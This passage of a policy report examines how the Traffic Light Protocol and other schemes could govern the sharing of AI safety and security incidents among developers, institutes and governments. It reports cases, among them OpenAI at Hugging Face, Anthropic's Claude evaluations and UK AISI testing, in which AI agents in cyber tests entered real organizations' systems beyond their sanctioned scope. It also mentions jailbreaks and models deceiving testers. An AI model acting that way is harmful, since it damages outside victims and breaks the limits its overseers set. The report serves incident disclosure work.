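The two companies could avoid the problem by agreeing on a caveat when they first exchange information. The caveat might allow the developer to send the list to SAFE immediately and to publish the number and type of files after 30 days, but never their names. An Information Exchange Policy could also set the dates in a form that software can read. The Linux Foundation promises confidential reporting in its announcement, but neither the announcement nor the alliance's short description of SAFE on its website mentions TLP.

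Confidentiality may matter more in SAFE than in many sharing schemes because members would be reporting their own agents' misconduct. The Linux Foundation compares the proposal to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to that system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbor, meaning legal protection for those who report. The 2015 act might cover some of what members share with each other, such as the method an agent used to get in. It would not protect a developer from a lawsuit over the break-in itself, and the developer's public report could help the plaintiff's lawyers.

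Under the draft, government agencies would also be invited as "non-controlling observers". A company might hesitate to describe a serious mistake with officials present, and a TLP label would not stop a regulator from investigating. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. But Nvidia helped write the draft, and he spoke within days of its publication, before any company had to report an incident under it.

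On 14 September the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the Open Secure AI Alliance had joined it. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments that month, so its deadlines did not yet bind anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, were not members of the alliance when Cybersecurity Dive reported on the draft in August. Unless they join or agree to follow SAFE's rules, the exchange would have to learn about their incidents from the victims or the news.

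## Sharing safety information among developers, institutes and governments

Much of what AI developers learn about their models' dangers is unrelated to attacks. For example, a developer may find that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen or tries to deceive its testers. CISA's playbook excludes safety topics and SAFE is still a draft, so developers and governments have looked for other ways to share such findings. The largest developers already use one scheme, and three others are only recommendations.

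### Who gets what, and who decides

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, announced the working scheme in March 2025. It is a voluntary agreement among the Forum's members. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participating firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

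They share three kinds of information: flaws in models, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats from people who try to gain access to a model or tamper with it; and "capabilities of concern", such as helping with biological weapons. The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information, which TLP does not. It permits nine uses: detecting threats, developing models safely, planning for incidents, testing models, improving safeguards, conducting safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems.

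The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update after the first year of its information-sharing agreement, reports that members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test datasets for cyber and biological risks. But the update gives no figures and describes no particular flaw that a member fixed, so outsiders have to rely on the Forum's claim that the sharing works. The agreement, as described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, restricted sharing to members. The Forum now plans to try sharing with other leading developers and is exploring how to include governments.

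The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) covers how much to reveal about tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. The Forum recommends publishing the research question, the general method and the main findings. Detailed methods and full descriptions of how an attack might unfold should go only to a trusted network, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers. Specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets should stay with the few people who need them to make decisions.

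The results can change which tier a piece of information belongs in. A report would normally name the models tested, unless that would point readers to one that is unusually helpful to an attacker and poorly protected. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted to publish techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put them in the trusted tier.

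In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell their counterparts in an international network. Thurnherr recommends that an institute share information by default unless it might be proprietary or a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. In those cases, the institute should withhold the information from the network for now, though it might tell a trusted ally. It should decide unclear cases one by one. For example, an institute can safely share definitions of an AI incident, but not detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies. It should withhold test results from an unreleased model, then decide case by case whether to share them after the model's release.

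O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts and made the most elaborate proposal, in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Dual-use capabilities, such as finding security flaws, could cause serious harm but may also help defenders. Anyone who finds one would tell a central coordinator, preferably in the US government. Developers would have a legal duty to report, while independent researchers could volunteer. The coordinator would send serious reports to "defenders" who can prepare before the finding becomes public. For a biological threat, these might include health agencies and companies that make DNA to order. The proposed office would have 15 staff and cost about $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports. The proposal built partly on reporting rules in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

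| Scheme | Who receives the information | What it is for | Who decides | Does it name TLP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member firms | Nine safety and security uses | The firm that shares, within the agreed categories | No |
| Frontier Model Forum tiers | The public, a trusted network, or a few decision-makers | Checking tests, improving them and fixing flaws | Whoever reports the test, guided by the tiers | No |
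| Thurnherr | An international network of institutes, or one ally | Common standards and better testing | The British or American institute | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues | A coordinator, then chosen defenders | Preparing defenses | The coordinator | Once, in an appendix |

Thurnherr uses a "red-amber-green analysis", which is unrelated to TLP despite the similar name. Its amber label means that a risk is unclear, not that only certain people may read the information. O'Brien and colleagues mention TLP as one of the less stringent ways their coordinator could protect information it passes on. They describe it as relying on the recipient's discretion, which is a little misleading because the source decides how widely the information may be shared.

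One possible host for their coordinator is the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That brief mention seems to be the closest anyone has come to proposing TLP for an AI safety institute. No proposal appears to work out how an institute would use the labels.

An institute that adopted TLP would have to give up some of the freedom Thurnherr assumes. If a developer sent the British institute a TLP:AMBER description of an unreleased model, the institute couldn't forward it to Japan's institute without the developer's agreement, even if its own analysis favored sharing. Japan's institute is neither part of the British one nor, ordinarily, its client. The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues propose would have a similar problem if a finder marked a report TLP:RED, because the coordinator's job is to pass reports on.

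### An illustration from the July 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI said its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had reported the breach the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. The news prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and identified all three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to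 contact the three organizations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and it had not yet reached the third when it published its account on 30 July.

Anthropic's post doesn't mention TLP. The labels below only illustrate how a developer in its position might divide up the information.

| Part | Contents | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the victim | Which systems the model entered, when, and what the victim should secure | TLP:AMBER, with permission to tell hired security firms, insurers, police and regulators |
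| Technical weakness | How the test environment came to have an internet connection | TLP:AMBER, sent to the company that supplied the environment |
| General lesson | Check every route to the internet before a test, and monitor the test as it runs | TLP:GREEN for organizations that test AI agents, then TLP:CLEAR |
| Public account | The number of incidents, the models involved, the cause and the repairs, without the victims' names | TLP:CLEAR |

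The notice to the victim is the hardest part to label. Under TLP:RED, the person who receives it couldn't pass it to the victim's administrators. Under plain TLP:AMBER, the victim couldn't share it with a security firm it hires, so the notice needs to add permission for that. The victim may also want to tell its customers or the press, and a developer shouldn't use a label to keep a victim quiet about its own break-in.

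The victim has more reason than the developer to want confidentiality, but the label protects the developer. TLP binds only recipients, so a developer that sends a TLP:AMBER notice can still name the victim in public. The victim would need a separate promise of confidentiality from the developer. Anthropic withheld the victims' names and most of the test transcripts to protect the victims, although no label required it to do so.

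Anthropic published its account six days after identifying the incidents, but it could have shared the general lesson earlier. A TLP:GREEN message on the first day might have led other developers to check their test environments sooner. Anthropic would have had little reason to keep the lesson at TLP:GREEN for long, since it reveals nothing about the victims and would be of little use to an attacker.

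A government institute may also need to label an incident of its own. UK AISI's *unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* describes how the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, during a test in which AI agents acted against real people and organizations. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the institute had disabled some safeguards on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute published a technical report. Under TLP, it was the source of the findings, although they also concerned two companies' products. TLP has no provision for the subjects of information to decide how it is shared, so an institute and a developer would have to settle the developer's role in their testing agreement.

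### The AI community and a developer's clients

A general lesson marked TLP:GREEN is meant for the cybersecurity community unless the developer names a different one. That would include a bank's security team that may never test an AI agent, but might exclude a university group that tests agents every week and has no ties to cybersecurity.

A warning shared only with the Forum's six member firms, an obvious alternative, would not have reached Hugging Face, which had just suffered the kind of incident the warning described. A wider community might include independent testers, safety institutes, developers of open models and academics. It could also include competitors in countries that the source's government regards as a security threat. Gekker and colleagues list membership criteria and tiered access among the questions that an AI sharing body has yet to settle. Until one does, a source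 would do better to name the intended groups than to rely on "the AI safety community".

A developer's customers are usually not its clients under TLP, because they buy access to a model rather than cybersecurity services. If a rival sends a developer a TLP:AMBER warning that a jailbreak works on both companies' models, the developer may fix its own model but may not warn a hospital that uses the model to answer patients' questions. FIRST wrote its definition of clients with security firms in mind, and it suits AI developers less well, since the hospital may need to switch off its chatbot until the fix arrives. The rival could add a caveat that lets the developer tell business customers what to do without describing the jailbreak.

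The answer changes if the developer also runs a security service for the hospital. If testing how well a model can break into computers is a cybersecurity service, Irregular's other customers might count as clients too. In that case, TLP:AMBER would let Irregular warn those that need to protect themselves from the same fault.

### Training on a competitor's information

If a developer sends a competitor a collection of jailbreaks marked TLP:AMBER, the label doesn't prevent the competitor from training a model on it, since training inside the competitor's own organization doesn't obviously disclose the collection to anyone new. The Permissible Actions Protocol wouldn't help much either, because it restricts actions that an attacker might notice.

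The Forum's agreement lets members use shared information to generate artificial examples and fine-tune (further train) a model on them to close known safety gaps, but not simply to make a better product. These purposes can be hard to separate. A dataset that teaches a model to recognize dangerous biology questions may also teach it some biology, and Thurnherr points out that research that makes AI systems safer also makes them more reliable. The source of the information would have trouble checking how a competitor used it, because it can't see the competitor's training data.

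A source that uses TLP could add a caveat such as "for testing and safety training only". But a signed agreement is a better place for this restriction, since a developer that gives a competitor valuable data will want a remedy if the competitor misuses it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest similar contracts for government, which would limit how agencies may use a report and set out what happens after a breach. Their report form would also leave out model architecture, datasets and training techniques, which is safer than trusting recipients not to use them.

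### Dangers that no patch removes

An embargo like the one on the PHP flaws allows time to prepare a fix. O'Brien and colleagues adapt this idea to AI, where an embargo would give defenders time to prepare for a dangerous capability before attackers learn of it or get access to a model that has it.

Some test findings remain dangerous to publish even after the model is changed, such as a workable way to make a pathogen more harmful. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a specific model weakness could be shared more widely after a patch, or after a set period such as 12 months. That seems reasonable for a jailbreak that no longer works, but a year's delay would do little to make the pathogen method safer to share. Under the Forum's tiers, full descriptions of the gravest threats stay mostly private, even within trusted networks.

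TLP labels don't expire, which is an advantage here, but their criteria fit less well. FIRST's reasons for choosing red or amber concern the privacy, reputation and operations of the organizations involved, while the pathogen method would endanger people who have no connection to any of them. The method is plainly unsuitable for TLP:CLEAR, but a source that chose TLP:RED would be stretching the definition. The label also can't make a recipient forget the method or stop a thief from copying the file. It is better not to send the most dangerous details unless the recipient can't act without them.

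Keeping everything secret would also be a mistake. Participants in the discussions behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) argued that public disclosure may be more valuable when a flaw has no patch, because users need to know what risk they are accepting. A developer can announce that a model has crossed a danger threshold, as the Forum's tiers allow, without explaining how to exploit the model.

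### The dispute over confidentiality

In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is ongoing and usually voluntary, from incident reporting, which is formal notice to an authority about a particular event. The Forum argues that companies will tell one another less if doing so can expose them to penalties or create a duty to report. It wants voluntary channels to handle near misses and early warnings, and the law to define precisely which incidents companies must report.

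The worry is plausible, given that some organizations reportedly stopped sharing cyber threat information when their legal protection lapsed in 2025. But the Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, and it wants them to help define what is reportable. Its argument is strongest when describing a near miss to peers would create a duty to report it to a regulator. If the event already met the legal definition of a reportable incident, the company should still have to tell the regulator, even if it told the Forum first.

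Critics worry about what companies will keep to themselves. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, asks whether a developer that found a serious problem would tell the world, tell the government in confidence or quietly patch it. The group proposes a voluntary national reporting hub. A supporter of federal reporting quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reports mandatory for deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction. Both proposals would keep the reporting of near misses voluntary.

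Company policies give developers wide discretion to withhold information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 25% for sharing information with industry and government because xAI's framework mostly describes what the company "may" do. The framework also lets xAI redact publications to protect public safety, national security or its intellectual property, and readers can't tell which reason applied to a given redaction. A TLP label also doesn't show why a source restricted sharing, and the reason may be to protect a reputation. Protecting a reputation is fair when the source is the victim of a break-in, but harder to defend when the source is a developer whose own model caused the harm.

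The Hugging Face case shows how quickly pressure to publish can build. By 24 July, AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, which promised a technical report "for everyone" after its review but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). Five days later, Fortune compared Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's update of seven bullet points. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's report.

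OpenAI's public announcement led Anthropic to find its own incidents. A confidential warning through the Forum might have had the same effect, because both companies are members. But then nobody outside the Forum would have known to ask whether other developers had checked.

Developers can also share incident information with an outsider without publishing it. Anthropic later signed an agreement that gives METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. METR can therefore examine evidence that the victims wouldn't want published. A TLP label could specify who else METR may share the information with, but it couldn't oblige Anthropic to give METR access.

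### When the law requires a report

Neither a TLP label nor a private agreement can cancel a legal duty to report. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report relevant information about serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under the act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Many near misses and minor intrusions would not meet this definition.

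The Frontier Model Forum cautions that tight deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they are set as though the company has already found the cause. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Its first search missed a fourth incident, which it disclosed on 9 September, and it then widened the search from 141,000 transcripts to 481 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Its July account was still useful without the fourth incident. A regulator can deal with the problem by accepting a short first report and asking for corrections later.

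Suppose an AI model that has already been released shuts down a hospital's systems, and patients are seriously harmed. The hospital sends the developer a list of the affected equipment, marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT. The developer would normally need the hospital's permission to share the list, but if the law requires the developer to give it to the AI Office, it must do so even if the hospital objects. The developer should tell the hospital and send only what the law requires.

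The developer can mark its report TLP:RED, but the act may still require the AI Office to share it with other authorities. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, which gives the developer and the hospital firmer protection than the label does. The hospital could have avoided confusion by adding a caveat that the developer may disclose whatever the law requires.
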